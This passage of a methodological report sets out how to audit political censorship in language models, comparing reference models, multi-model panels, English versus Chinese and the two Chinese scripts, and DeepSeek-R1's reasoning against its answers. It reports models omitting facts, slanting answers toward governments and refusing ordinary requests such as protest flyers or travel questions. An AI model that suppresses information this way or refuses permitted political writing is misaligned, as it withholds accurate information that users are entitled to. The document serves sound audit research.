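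This is good evidence against a general weakness in the Chinese models, but weaker evidence against ignorance of particular events. Pan and Xu chose the control topics using their own judgement, then confirmed that information on each was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. The control topics are therefore both less sensitive and better covered on the Chinese web. A model that had read a great deal about Deng Xiaoping but nothing about the 2009 protests in Shishou would produce the same pattern with no instruction to suppress anything. Pan and Xu also compared each model's refusals in Chinese and English, and found that the language made much less difference than whether the developer was American or Chinese.

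The controls are also better suited to studying refusals than omissions. They include Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine, Hong Kong's National Security Law and the effect of China's Belt and Road investments on human rights. Pan and Xu classed such topics as less sensitive because the government allows discussion of them, or publicises its own account, but censors particular viewpoints. A model can answer all 30 questions at full length and still omit those viewpoints.

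Topics that look safe can still trigger refusals. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. An auditor who used tourism as a control topic would have counted this refusal as ordinary failure and subtracted it, underestimating DeepSeek's suppression.

Two other patterns suggest that regulation is a cause. BaiChuan refused most often about democratic movements and ethnic issues, and seldom about leaders and policies. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, which could explain its low refusal rate, and one early model cannot establish a trend. Pan and Xu therefore conclude that other explanations cannot account for the whole gap, though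 each may account for part of it.

### Government pressure on the comparison model

The Interim Measures apply only in mainland China, where the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so OpenAI and Meta have no direct duty under them to make their models withhold anything from an auditor in London or Taipei.

Chinese state media can still reach these models through their training text. Waight and colleagues found state-scripted news in a large open collection of training text and also tested whether commercial models had encountered such material. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT and Claude models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. When the researchers asked the same political questions in both languages, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions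 in 69% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Osmonbekov notes that this doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the developers. But it does mean that an American model's answer in Chinese may already lean towards the account the auditor wants to test.

This influence may affect which topics models avoid as well as their tone. Noels and colleagues cite Ahmed and Knockel (2024), who found that Western models avoided topics prohibited in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An auditor who wants Chinese-language reference answers from an American model might therefore ask in both scripts.

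Western developers are also subject to their own governments. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the Commission's premise speculative. The proposal is very different from the Interim Measures and has little obvious bearing on how an American model describes Tiananmen. It could matter more for questions about American politics, where the developer has a reason to consider how Washington will react. An auditor should therefore choose a comparison model for each topic, and avoid one whose developer answers to a government involved in the dispute.

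### When the comparison model refuses

The main evidence that Western models also refuse political requests comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026, the Board asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten jurisdictions. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

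On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The Board sent the requests in English from an internet address in Australia, where such criticism is legal, and switched off the cloud services' optional filters. Two of the ten models came from DeepSeek, so the averages are not purely Western. Leaving those two out changes the averages only slightly, to about 34% and 16%, if each model counts equally.

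American models differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether DeepSeek-R1 suppresses criticism of restrictive governments. It refused 30% of requests about them and 4% of requests about permissive ones. The table subtracts the refusal rates of five possible comparison models from DeepSeek-R1's, first for the restrictive jurisdictions alone and then with the permissive ones as a control.

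| Comparison model | Refusals, restrictive | Refusals, permissive | R1's excess (points) | R1's excess after control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | +30 | +26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% | +6 | +25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% | 0 | −3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% | 0 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% | −29 | −17 |

Against Grok, R1 looks heavily censored. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it looks unusually free. The control helps with GPT-5.2, which is about equally cautious everywhere, so subtracting its general caution reveals R1's extra refusals about restrictive countries. It cannot help with Claude or Llama, because they also refuse more about those countries. (These rates pool five countries, so they do not show how R1 treats China in particular.)

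The models' stated reasons do not explain the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four out of five flyers against Turkey's President Erdogan, once citing a rule that covered political figures from every country, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, when refusing requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable and says it cannot determine the cause. Training text, safety training and deliberate restrictions could each have contributed.

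Taiwan is an awkward case for an auditor who wants to use Western models as the reference on Chinese politics. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Opus 4, the rates were 82.5% and 47.5%. The Board's figures for some other models need checking before use. Its table on Taiwan lists a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, but the Board writes elsewhere that this model refused no request for criticism. The numbers agree with the Board's other results if the labels on the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI rows are out of order, in which case the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3. The Claude figures are consistent with those results either way.

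Refusing to write a flyer is not quite suppression as defined here, because the user has asked for criticism, not information. GPT and Llama models refused almost none of the factual questions in Pan and Xu's study. So the assumption that American models have no political refusals of their own holds fairly well for factual questions about China, at least for the models they tested, but fails for requests to criticise a government. An auditor can't assume that a model that rarely refuses one of these tasks will rarely refuse the other.

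Older Western chatbots also refused some factual questions. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025), a three-language audit, examined whether safeguards in ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard hid information that the Russian government considers harmful. It found that Bard refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian. Best of AI, a site that summarises AI news, reported that Bard was also more likely than its competitors to give false information in Russian and Ukrainian. Google has since replaced Bard, so the finding is mainly of historical interest. But an auditor who had used Bard as the Russian-language reference for Yandex's Alice would have had no answers about Putin to compare with Alice's, and would have concluded that refusing was normal.

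Western models refuse some questions about Western politics. When Noels and colleagues questioned Google's Gemini with its default safety filters on, it refused most often when asked about political figures from the United States and other developed countries. If Gemini were the reference for questions about American politicians, a Chinese model could easily appear more open than the norm.

### Slant in the comparison model's opinions

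A comparison model that answers every question can still be a poor standard for favourability. The Oversight Board asked ten models for yes-or-no opinions on whether leaders and institutions were doing a good job and whether users should support or protest against them. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about China were favourable, compared with 2% of 60 for Grok 4 Fast. An auditor using Grok as the reference would measure a 98-percentage-point pro-Beijing slant in DeepSeek-V3.

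But Grok was also favourable to Chile only 2% of the time and to the United States 3%, though it was favourable to Taiwan 49% of the time. It seems to answer negatively about most governments, as the Board suggests some models may do by default, so much of the 98-point gap could come from Grok's general negativity. Comparing DeepSeek's answers across countries gives better evidence of a slant, because the model stays the same. DeepSeek-V3 was favourable to Japan 47% of the time, and the older DeepSeek-R1 was favourable to China 84% of the time and to Turkey 2%.

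Even this comparison doesn't supply a reference answer, since nobody has shown how favourable an unslanted model should be to China, Japan or Turkey. The questions are evaluative, so a good reference attributes positions to the people who hold them. A comparison model's "yes" or "no" can be at most one of those positions.

A verdict favourable to the government can also come from concern for the user. Of 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 133 mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive countries. The Board's scoring still counts "no, there are no good reasons to protest" as favourable to the government. An auditor who used this score to measure slant would mistake some safety warnings for political support.

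### A panel in place of a single model

Since single models differ so much, an auditor might question many of them and use whatever most of them mention, which gives a panel consensus. Whether this helps depends on the kind of error. Suppose each model's answer can be scored as the truth, plus a bias *b* that all the panel's members share, plus an individual error *e*. The average over *n* models is then

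truth + *b* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n*.

If the individual errors are independent, the last term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but the shared bias *b* does not change. A large panel therefore protects the auditor against one model's quirks, such as Claude's caution about Taiwan, but not against gaps that most models share because they were trained on similar text.

Noels and colleagues used a panel in their 2025 audit. Their 14 models included DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan from China, GigaChat and YandexGPT from Russia, seven American models, one French and one Israeli. The American models included two versions of Gemini and two of Llama, so Google and Meta each had two votes. Developers have since replaced these 2024 models, so the study is now most useful as an example of the method.

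Noels and colleagues asked each model to describe 2,371 political figures in the official United Nations languages it supported, and collected about 156,000 answers. They then used a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check each description for praise and accusations based on three lists: internationally prohibited crimes, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. An item, such as a war crime, entered the reference if at least 80% of the models with a valid description mentioned it. If any other model left the item out, they counted this as an omission, which they call "soft censorship".

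The 80% threshold largely determines which omissions such an audit can find. With 14 valid descriptions, 80% is 11.2, so an item needs 12 mentions to enter the reference. If all three Chinese models omit a fact about a Chinese leader, at most 11 models can mention it, so the fact is left out of the reference and the audit records no omission for any of the three. An item is excluded whenever more than a fifth of the valid answers omit it, so three omissions are enough when there are 14 or fewer valid answers. With 10 to 14 valid answers, two omissions are never enough, so the audit can record at most two models as omitting the same item. The method is designed to catch a model that omits what other models from its country mention, and it cannot detect an omission that all three Chinese models share.

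A simple majority would have the opposite problem, because eight mentions out of 14 would be enough and the nine models that are neither Chinese nor Russian could set the reference alone. Auditors would then fault the Chinese and Russian models for omitting items that mainly the other models mention. Under the 80% rule, when all 14 models give valid answers, an item enters the reference only if at least three of the five Chinese and Russian models mention it.

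Refusals disturb this balance because a model that refuses is left out of the count. If all three Chinese models refuse to describe a dissident, 11 models remain and the threshold falls to nine. The nine models from outside China and Russia can then set the reference without GigaChat or YandexGPT, and the audit will record an omission for either Russian model if it leaves out a reference item. The panel's reference on a Chinese dissident can therefore be fuller when Chinese models refuse openly than when they give a sanitised description. Both behaviours occur in practice. DeepSeek and Qwen refused relatively often about Chinese figures, while Wenxiaoyan rarely refused but omitted a lot.

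In the English answers about crimes, the panel reached a consensus for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China (16%), compared with 102 of the 408 born in other Asian countries (25%). With only nine figures, a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Noels and colleagues recognise that they cannot easily distinguish censorship from disagreement where consensus is rare, and that a mostly Western panel may overstate omissions by non-Western models. The consensus rule could also understate omissions, because it hides any that all three Chinese models share.

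Short answers can also be mistaken for censorship. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT had high omission rates and gave the shortest answers, averaging 1,000 to 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that models process) against nearly 2,900 for DeepSeek. Noels and colleagues did not control for length. Claude's presence in this group suggests that some of the measured "soft censorship" is a matter of style. An auditor could reduce the problem by asking every model for an answer of the same length, or by asking directly about each missing item.

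### Findings that hold only relative to a panel

The same dependence on the panel appears when researchers look inside models instead of at their answers. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a shared library of "features", patterns of internal activity that tend to appear on particular kinds of text, on a panel of four models. They then tried to reproduce a fifth model's activity from that library. If *h* is the fifth model's activity on a passage, *z* the panel's feature activity on the same passage, and *D* the best linear translation from one to the other, then the residual is

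*r* = *h* − *Dz*.

The residual contains whatever the panel's features cannot reproduce, and Wu and Che searched it for political content.

The researchers tested Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, against a panel of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo, all of which they describe as Western-trained. The library reproduced Qwen's internal activity poorly. When they replaced that activity with the reconstruction, Qwen's next-token predictions changed about seven times as much as when Qwen had been part of the panel. The residual, meaning the activity the library failed to reproduce, contained a cluster of political themes, including emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights.

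To see whether these features affected Qwen's answers, Wu and Che suppressed them while the model was writing. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 100% to 64% on one set of prompts, and the share of its answers with a law-and-order framing fell from 100% to 42% on another. Its answers to 100 questions on subjects such as mathematics and cooking hardly changed. The features therefore seem to contribute to the refusals and the framing. But Wu and Che used an automated rubric to score the answers, and they found no political prompts on which Qwen started out neutral.

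Wu and Che call the finding "panel-relative". If the panel had included models whose training was closer to Qwen's, the shared library might have absorbed the same themes, and they would not have stood out. Anything that all the panel's members share counts as normal. Their second experiment, which held out the French model Mistral and compared it with a panel that included Qwen, supports this caution. The library reproduced Mistral much better than it had reproduced Qwen, but Mistral's residual also contained political themes, such as denying protest permits in the name of public order. Without that comparison, an auditor might have taken the political content in Qwen's residual as a sign of Chinese censorship.

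Wu and Che recommend that audit reports name the panel and describe how the auditor built the prompts. The same practice would suit audits that compare answers. Anyone can check the claim "DeepSeek refused about 36% of these questions in Chinese, and GPT-4o refused almost none" against the two models. To claim that "DeepSeek suppresses 36% of political information", an auditor also needs evidence that the model had learned the answers, and a reference for what it should have told the user.

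## The same model in English as the reference

An auditor who compares two developers' models has to work out how much of the difference comes from caution, training data or ability. Comparing one model's answers to the same question in Chinese and English avoids most of that work, because the developer, the model's size and the training method are the same and only the language differs. The auditor can then use the English answer as the reference for the Chinese one.

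Let *s*(L) be the amount by which suppression shifts a model's answer in language L. Let *o*(L) be the shift from everything else that varies with language, such as what its speakers write, how much of it the model has read, and how a translator worded the question. The cross-language gap is then

gap = [*s*(Chinese) − *s*(English)] + [*o*(Chinese) − *o*(English)].

The main advantage of this design is that any quirk affecting both languages equally cancels out, but so does any suppression that affects both equally. An auditor who reads the gap between the Chinese and English answers as suppression in Chinese assumes that the model suppresses nothing in English and that all other influences are equal.

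### The case for English

Waight and colleagues call English "a reasonable counterfactual" because it dominates training text and acts as an internal pivot, meaning that a model does part of its processing in representations close to English even when the question and answer are in another language. On this view, the English answer is roughly the answer the model would give without the influence of text in the other language.

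An auditor of suppression needs a broader claim than this. Waight and colleagues wanted to know how Chinese state media changes a model's answers, so they needed an estimate of the answers without that influence. The model's English answers can provide that estimate and still be wrong about China, because English writing has its own gaps and slants. The argument is also weaker for a model trained on a large share of Chinese text.

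Their training experiment with Llama 2 gives some idea of how well English works as a counterfactual. They trained copies of the model on three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other web text. All three made the model's Chinese answers more favourable to China's government, and the scripted news had the largest effect.

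When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the copy trained on scripted news called China a democratic country, unlike the original model. After the same number of documents, the copy trained on web text still called China autocratic, while the copy trained on unscripted news said China was not an autocracy and described a hybrid system.

The scripted news had its largest effect in Chinese and smaller effects in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. This supports the idea that comparing languages can reveal the influence of state media. But the training also changed the model's English answers, so a comparison with English would have understated that influence. Ordinary web text changed the Chinese answers too, so some gap between languages can appear without any scripted news.

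### Chinese and English answers side by side

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and Chinese. Nine research assistants read the answers in unlabelled pairs, translated into the same language, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions that were not about China, they chose it about 50% of the time, as they would have by guessing.

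The control questions rule out the explanation that the assistants simply preferred the style of translated answers or that of originals. Such a preference should have made their choices lopsided on the control questions too, and they weren't.

The 75.3% figure measures how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model whose Chinese answers were always very slightly more favourable would score 100%, while one with a few extremely favourable answers could score much less. The figure also doesn't show whether the Chinese answer left anything out. An answer can be more favourable to a government because it omits arrests or because it describes the same arrests in gentler words.

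For a larger audit, Waight and colleagues used a judge model and 828 questions about six countries. The Chinese answers were not consistently more favorable to the United States or Britain, so the models were not simply more positive in Chinese. The Chinese answers were more favorable to Russia and North Korea in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the country and model. On China, the larger, more capable model from each company showed the stronger effect, with the Chinese answer more favorable in 88.2% of comparisons for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and in 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5.

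Because researchers' questions may be more pointed than those of ordinary users, Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Answers in Chinese were again more favourable than answers in English.

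### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so Waight and colleagues also tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. They asked roughly 134 questions per country, in the local language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more likely the models were to favour its government in the local language. The researchers describe this result as correlational and attribute it to state-controlled media making up more of the available text in such languages.

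They then replaced English with Chinese and, separately, with Spanish as the comparison language, and the pattern remained. This is evidence that the result does not depend on a peculiarity of English. If English text were equally harsh about all governments, every country's gap would grow by a similar amount and the correlation would hardly change. But if it were harsh only about governments that control the press, that bias could create the correlation by itself. The check makes this explanation less likely, because Chinese and Spanish text would have to share the same bias.

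But the check does not make English a neutral reference. In the countries with the freest press, the two GPT models tended to be slightly less favourable to the government in the local language than in English. An auditor who treated English as neutral would have to conclude that the models were biased against these governments. A simpler explanation is that local journalists criticise their own government more than English-language writers do. Waight and colleagues point to research suggesting that competition between news outlets increases demand for negative news.

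### The 2026 replication

Waight and colleagues ran these audits in 2023 and 2024 on GPT and Claude models that their developers have since replaced. Because the results could have been out of date by the time *Nature* published the article in 2026, the team repeated the memorised-phrase tests, the Chinese-English comparison and the cross-national audit on current models and published the results on a companion site.

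The main results held. Every current model tested still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and newer models tended to be more positive in Chinese than older ones. Across 38 countries, press freedom correlated at −0.89 with favourability in the local language relative to English. Newer models also completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media at much higher rates. That could partly reflect larger models' better memory for text of all kinds, since the rates for state media were at or above those for general web text, but not always far above.

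The replication also showed a serious weakness in using English as the reference. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable to China in both languages, and in spot checks its English answers contained official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". An auditor who treated those answers as unsuppressed would have measured only how much more favourable to China the Chinese-language answers were.

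The researchers found this by comparing nine models with one another in the same language. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of many pairwise contests into a single ranking. Each model *i* receives a score *β*ᵢ, chosen so that the probability of a judge finding its answer more favourable to China than model *j*'s is

exp(*β*ᵢ) / [exp(*β*ᵢ) + exp(*β*ⱼ)].

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both English and Chinese. Although the ranking is relative to the other eight models, it shows that DeepSeek's English answers were a poor baseline.

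### Suppression that leaves little or no gap

Developers can teach a model to avoid a subject in every language. All the models Pan and Xu tested refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than the developer's country.

Suppose a Chinese model refuses 40% of sensitive questions in Chinese and 30% in English, while a comparison model with the same knowledge refuses 2% in either language. An auditor who used the Chinese model's English answers as the reference would report 10 percentage points of suppression. Against the comparison model, the figure would be 38. The English reference would miss 28 of those points because the Chinese model's refusal rate in English is also 28 points above the comparison model's.

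Lim and Röttger (2026) studied tone in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* and found a different balance between the effects of language and model origin. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues. Each model received 36,000 requests, half in each language. A judge model classified every response on a scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical, or as a refusal. Lim and Röttger measured how much the spread of responses changed with the language and between American and Chinese models.

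The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average was 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for the model's origin, so language mattered slightly more. Language mattered most on issues about China, while origin tended to matter more on issues about the United States.

These findings do not necessarily conflict. Pan and Xu mainly counted refusals of factual questions, while Lim and Röttger mainly measured the stance of written texts. A developer can train a model to refuse a topic in every language, but the tone of an essay may depend more on the model's training data in that language. If so, the English reference is better suited to finding differences in favourability than refusals. The two studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation is tentative.

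Waight and colleagues point out that a company could close the gap between languages by translating every question into a single language behind the scenes, or by training the model extensively to answer consistently. Users would then get the same answer in Chinese and English, but state media could still influence that answer. An auditor who saw no gap would not know whether the company had removed the influence or made it equal in both languages.

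### When English is not the accurate side

Even a large gap does not show that the English answer is right. Lim and Röttger concluded that requests in English tend to produce text that favours the United States and disfavours China, while requests in Chinese tend to do the reverse. For issues about China, the table merges their two favourable categories into one and their two critical categories into another. The remaining responses were neutral or refusals.

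| Model | English, favourable | English, critical | Chinese, favourable | Chinese, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 33% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 12% | 40% | 22% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 34% | 38% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 | 13% | 27% | 39% | 11% |

In English, all four models wrote more critical texts than favourable ones. In Chinese, all but Llama did the opposite. GPT-4o-mini's texts were favourable 20 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English. That gap means too many favourable texts in Chinese if English is the reference, or too few in English if Chinese is, and the figures don't show which reference is right.

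The choice of issues makes it even harder to find a neutral level. Lim and Röttger took the issues about China from American news outlets. These issues include the treatment of the Uyghurs, cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade, and a fair account of some of them would be critical of China. On others, such as China's push for technological self-reliance, people can reasonably disagree about the policy's merits. A single percentage for all 30 issues doesn't show whether a model left out a fact or gave a different opinion.

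Some of the shift may also come from a general tendency to be more positive in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini's share of favourable texts also rose on issues about the United States, from 22% to 27%. Subtracting that increase would reduce its 20-point shift on China to 15 points. This correction is rough, because the list of American issues included China and Russia strengthening their ties against the United States, and a text that praises this is hardly favourable to the United States.

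Numerical questions offer a clearer test because an auditor can compare both answers with an outside count. Kazenwadel and Steinert did this in the *Journal of Peace Research* version of their study, for which they asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in Israeli and Turkish airstrikes. That version also revises their earlier estimate of the gap between languages. The death tolls in GPT-3.5's answers were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with uncertainties of 11 and 12 points, respectively.

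Kazenwadel and Steinert checked GPT-3.5's figures for Israeli strikes against Arabic news reports from the days after each strike and found them too high in both Hebrew and Arabic. The news reports agreed fairly well with the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose records draw largely on international media. The Hebrew figures were therefore closer to the record on average, although still wrong, whereas an auditor might expect the lower figures, in the attacker's language, to be the distorted ones.

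Suppose news reports support a count of 5 deaths, the model gives 10 in Hebrew and 15 in Arabic, and the auditor uses the Arabic answer as the reference. The Hebrew answer then looks a third too low, even though it is twice the count in the news reports. The Arabic answer is three times that count.

Kazenwadel and Steinert think GPT-3.5 confused individual strikes with deadlier, better-known attacks, or gave cumulative totals instead. Either mistake could happen without suppression. In Turkish, the model often answered questions about strikes on Kurdish targets by describing how the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, had abducted 13 Turks and killed them in a cave.

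The model did give more evasive answers in the attacker's language, either denying that the strike had happened or describing a different event. There were 50 such answers in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. When the researchers scored these answers as zero deaths, the average gap exceeded 50%. Thin news coverage may explain many of the evasive answers, at least in Turkish, since a search of Turkish news found a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes.

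GPT-3.5 is now of historical interest. Kazenwadel and Steinert found the same trends in GPT-4, but they repeated the test on only ten strikes from each conflict. They also did not ask about any of the strikes in English. They left out wars involving English-speaking countries because models perform significantly better in English, and that better performance is a reason to use English as the reference. But English is the attacker's language in American strikes in Iraq or Afghanistan. If the pattern they found extends to those wars, a model would be more likely to deny an attack when asked in English, and an auditor would be wrong to assume that the English answer is the complete one.

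### Simplified and traditional Chinese

Auditors can keep the advantages of comparing a model with itself by choosing a closer reference than English. Ahmed and Knockel (2024), in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, proposed asking a model the same question in simplified Chinese characters, which are used in mainland China, and in traditional ones. The words and grammar can stay the same, but the model receives different character codes and may draw on different training text.

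Their paper was a proposal with some exploratory tests. In those tests, the traditional answers were more critical of the Chinese government and gave more detail about human rights abuses. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) then carried out a full study of seven American models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*.

In one pair of ChatGPT answers about the Uyghurs, the simplified Chinese answer described farming, music and festivals, and mentioned only "some tense relations" with the Han majority. The traditional Chinese answer described surveillance, forced indoctrination and mass detention. Using the traditional Chinese answer as the reference makes the other's omission of these abuses clear. But it also stated as fact that China was committing genocide, whereas a good reference would attribute that label to those who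 use it.

Ahmed and colleagues used 582 keywords that trigger censorship on the Chinese internet, the names of 500 political prisoners, and 65 other subjects with a history of censorship. They asked each model to "tell me about" every subject ten times in each script. They used 491 random nouns with no political meaning as controls. If a model had less training in one script, its answers about these nouns should also differ between scripts.

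They tested for what they call censorship bias in four ways: comparing refusals, measuring how opinionated the answers were, running a classifier trained to recognise censored text, and checking which positive and negative adjectives the answers associated with each subject. They ran each test twice, once with the question in Chinese and once with the question in English and an instruction to answer in one of the two scripts. Each model showed a significant difference on three to six of the eight tests. With a 5% threshold, eight independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34), but three or more significant differences in every model are very unlikely to be due to chance.

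The meaning of the differences is less certain, especially for refusals. The seven models refused 9,835 times in traditional Chinese and 7,850 times in simplified. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for most of that difference, but four other models also refused more in traditional characters. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more in simplified ones. Ahmed and colleagues counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, since it could reflect different safety training in the two scripts. An auditor who used traditional Chinese as the reference would find most of these models more open in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. Sexual content was the largest category of refusals, which suggests that many refusals had little to do with politics.

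The test for opinions has a similar problem. Ahmed and colleagues added each answer's positive and negative sentiment scores, and took less opinionated answers in simplified Chinese as a sign of suppression. They found more neutral answers in simplified characters overall. But a neutral tone is a fault only if the model has withheld something. On a sovereignty dispute, a neutral answer that attributes each position may be better than an opinionated one, yet it would score worse on this test.

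Ahmed and colleagues' classifier compares censored with uncensored Chinese text more directly. They trained it on 587,819 articles from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that must follow Chinese censorship rules, and on Chinese Wikipedia, which is blocked in China. It distinguished new articles from the two sites almost perfectly. It also labelled 93% of Chinese state media articles as censored and 87% of articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored.

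That is good performance, but the two encyclopedias also differ in style and in what their editors care about, as do the two sets of news, and the classifier may have learned some of those differences. A high score therefore shows that an answer resembles text published under censorship, not that it omits any particular fact. When the researchers asked in Chinese, four of the seven models produced significantly more such answers in simplified than in traditional characters.

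The random nouns help control for differences in general ability. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused questions about them at a significantly different rate in Chinese. They are less useful for political differences, because people in Taipei and Beijing may describe umbrellas similarly and still disagree about the Communist Party for reasons other than censorship. Traditional Chinese text comes largely from places with their own disputes with Beijing. It is probably a better reference than simplified text for what Chinese censors remove, but not a neutral one for Taiwan's status.

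### Errors that translation adds

Most cross-language audits need translation, which can create a gap by changing a phrase's political tone even when its dictionary meaning stays the same. This happens with some of the issues in Lim and Röttger's study. The Chinese version uses *zhiguo zhi dao*, a dignified, classical-sounding phrase meaning roughly "the way of governing a country", for "Xi Jinping's approach to governance". It uses *fangshi*, an everyday word for a method, for the American "approach" to Boeing's safety failures.

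The phrase about Xi may invite a more respectful essay. That issue and "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" were both among the five issues about China with the largest difference between languages for GPT-4o-mini and for Llama 3.3. The English phrase "foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert manipulation more strongly than a literal Chinese translation does. The researchers translated the issues by hand and aimed for accuracy, and wording alone is unlikely to explain a pattern across 60 issues. But it could inflate the gap on the issues an auditor would find most suspicious.

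Comparing the two Chinese scripts avoids much but not all of this. Several traditional characters can correspond to one simplified character, so converting from simplified to traditional requires guessing. Ahmed and colleagues therefore translated the subjects they had written in English into traditional Chinese first, and then into simplified. Converting characters also leaves vocabulary unchanged, but Taiwan and the mainland use different words for many things, including software, so a converted question may look slightly foreign to readers in one of the two places.

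The translator may also have to choose between political terms before any conversion. In their 2024 sample questions, Ahmed and Knockel called the Uyghurs *Weiwu'erzu*, their name as an officially recognised ethnic group in China. The 2025 study used *Weiwu'erren*, which means Uyghur people. Each study used the same term in both scripts, so the choice could not bias one script's wording against the other's. It could still affect how much official language the model used in both.

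Translating the answers for analysis can add errors. Kazenwadel and Steinert had GPT-3.5 translate their questions and its own answers, then asked native speakers to check a random sample. They chose death tolls partly because a number is less sensitive to wording than a description. A verb softened in translation could change a favourability score but would not change their result. Waight and colleagues had their judge model compare the answers both with and without translation, which helps show whether translation produced the gap.

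An auditor can test the questions in a similar way before drawing any conclusion about suppression. Two translators can independently translate each question into Chinese, and the auditor can put both versions to the model. If the two Chinese answers differ from each other as much as they differ from the English answer, wording alone may explain the gap between the Chinese and English answers.

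## The model's own reasoning and reworded questions as references

Comparing answers in two languages brings in the slants of what people write in each language and usually a translator's choices. An auditor can avoid both by staying in one language and taking the reference from the audited model itself. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the auditor can check whether the answer omits anything in that reasoning. The auditor can also reword a refused question to make it less political and see whether the model then answers.

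With these references, the auditor only has to list what the model wrote in its reasoning and then left out of its answer, which doesn't require a view on the disputed fact. Two auditors who disagree about what happened at Tiananmen could still agree on that list.

### Reasoning and answers in DeepSeek-R1

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* made this comparison for DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025. The researchers took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, which preserves articles that China's authorities have suppressed. They asked R1 in Chinese, "Please comment on this social issue in China", followed by the topic. As a baseline, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, including the 9/11 attacks, global warming and internet censorship in Iran, and dropped "in China" from the request.

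They counted two types of censorship. In Type 1, R1 gives neither reasoning nor an answer. In Type 2, the reasoning is on topic but the answer isn't. They divided the number of the topic's keywords in the answer by the number in the reasoning, and counted every score of zero as Type 2.

| Prompts | Number | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 646 | 12 (1.9%) | 72 (11.1%) |
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 0 |

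Four of the Type 1 cases were error messages reading "Content Exists Risk", and eight were blank. The 11.1% figure is a share of all 646 prompts, not of the non-empty replies as the paper describes it. Most Type 2 cases involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

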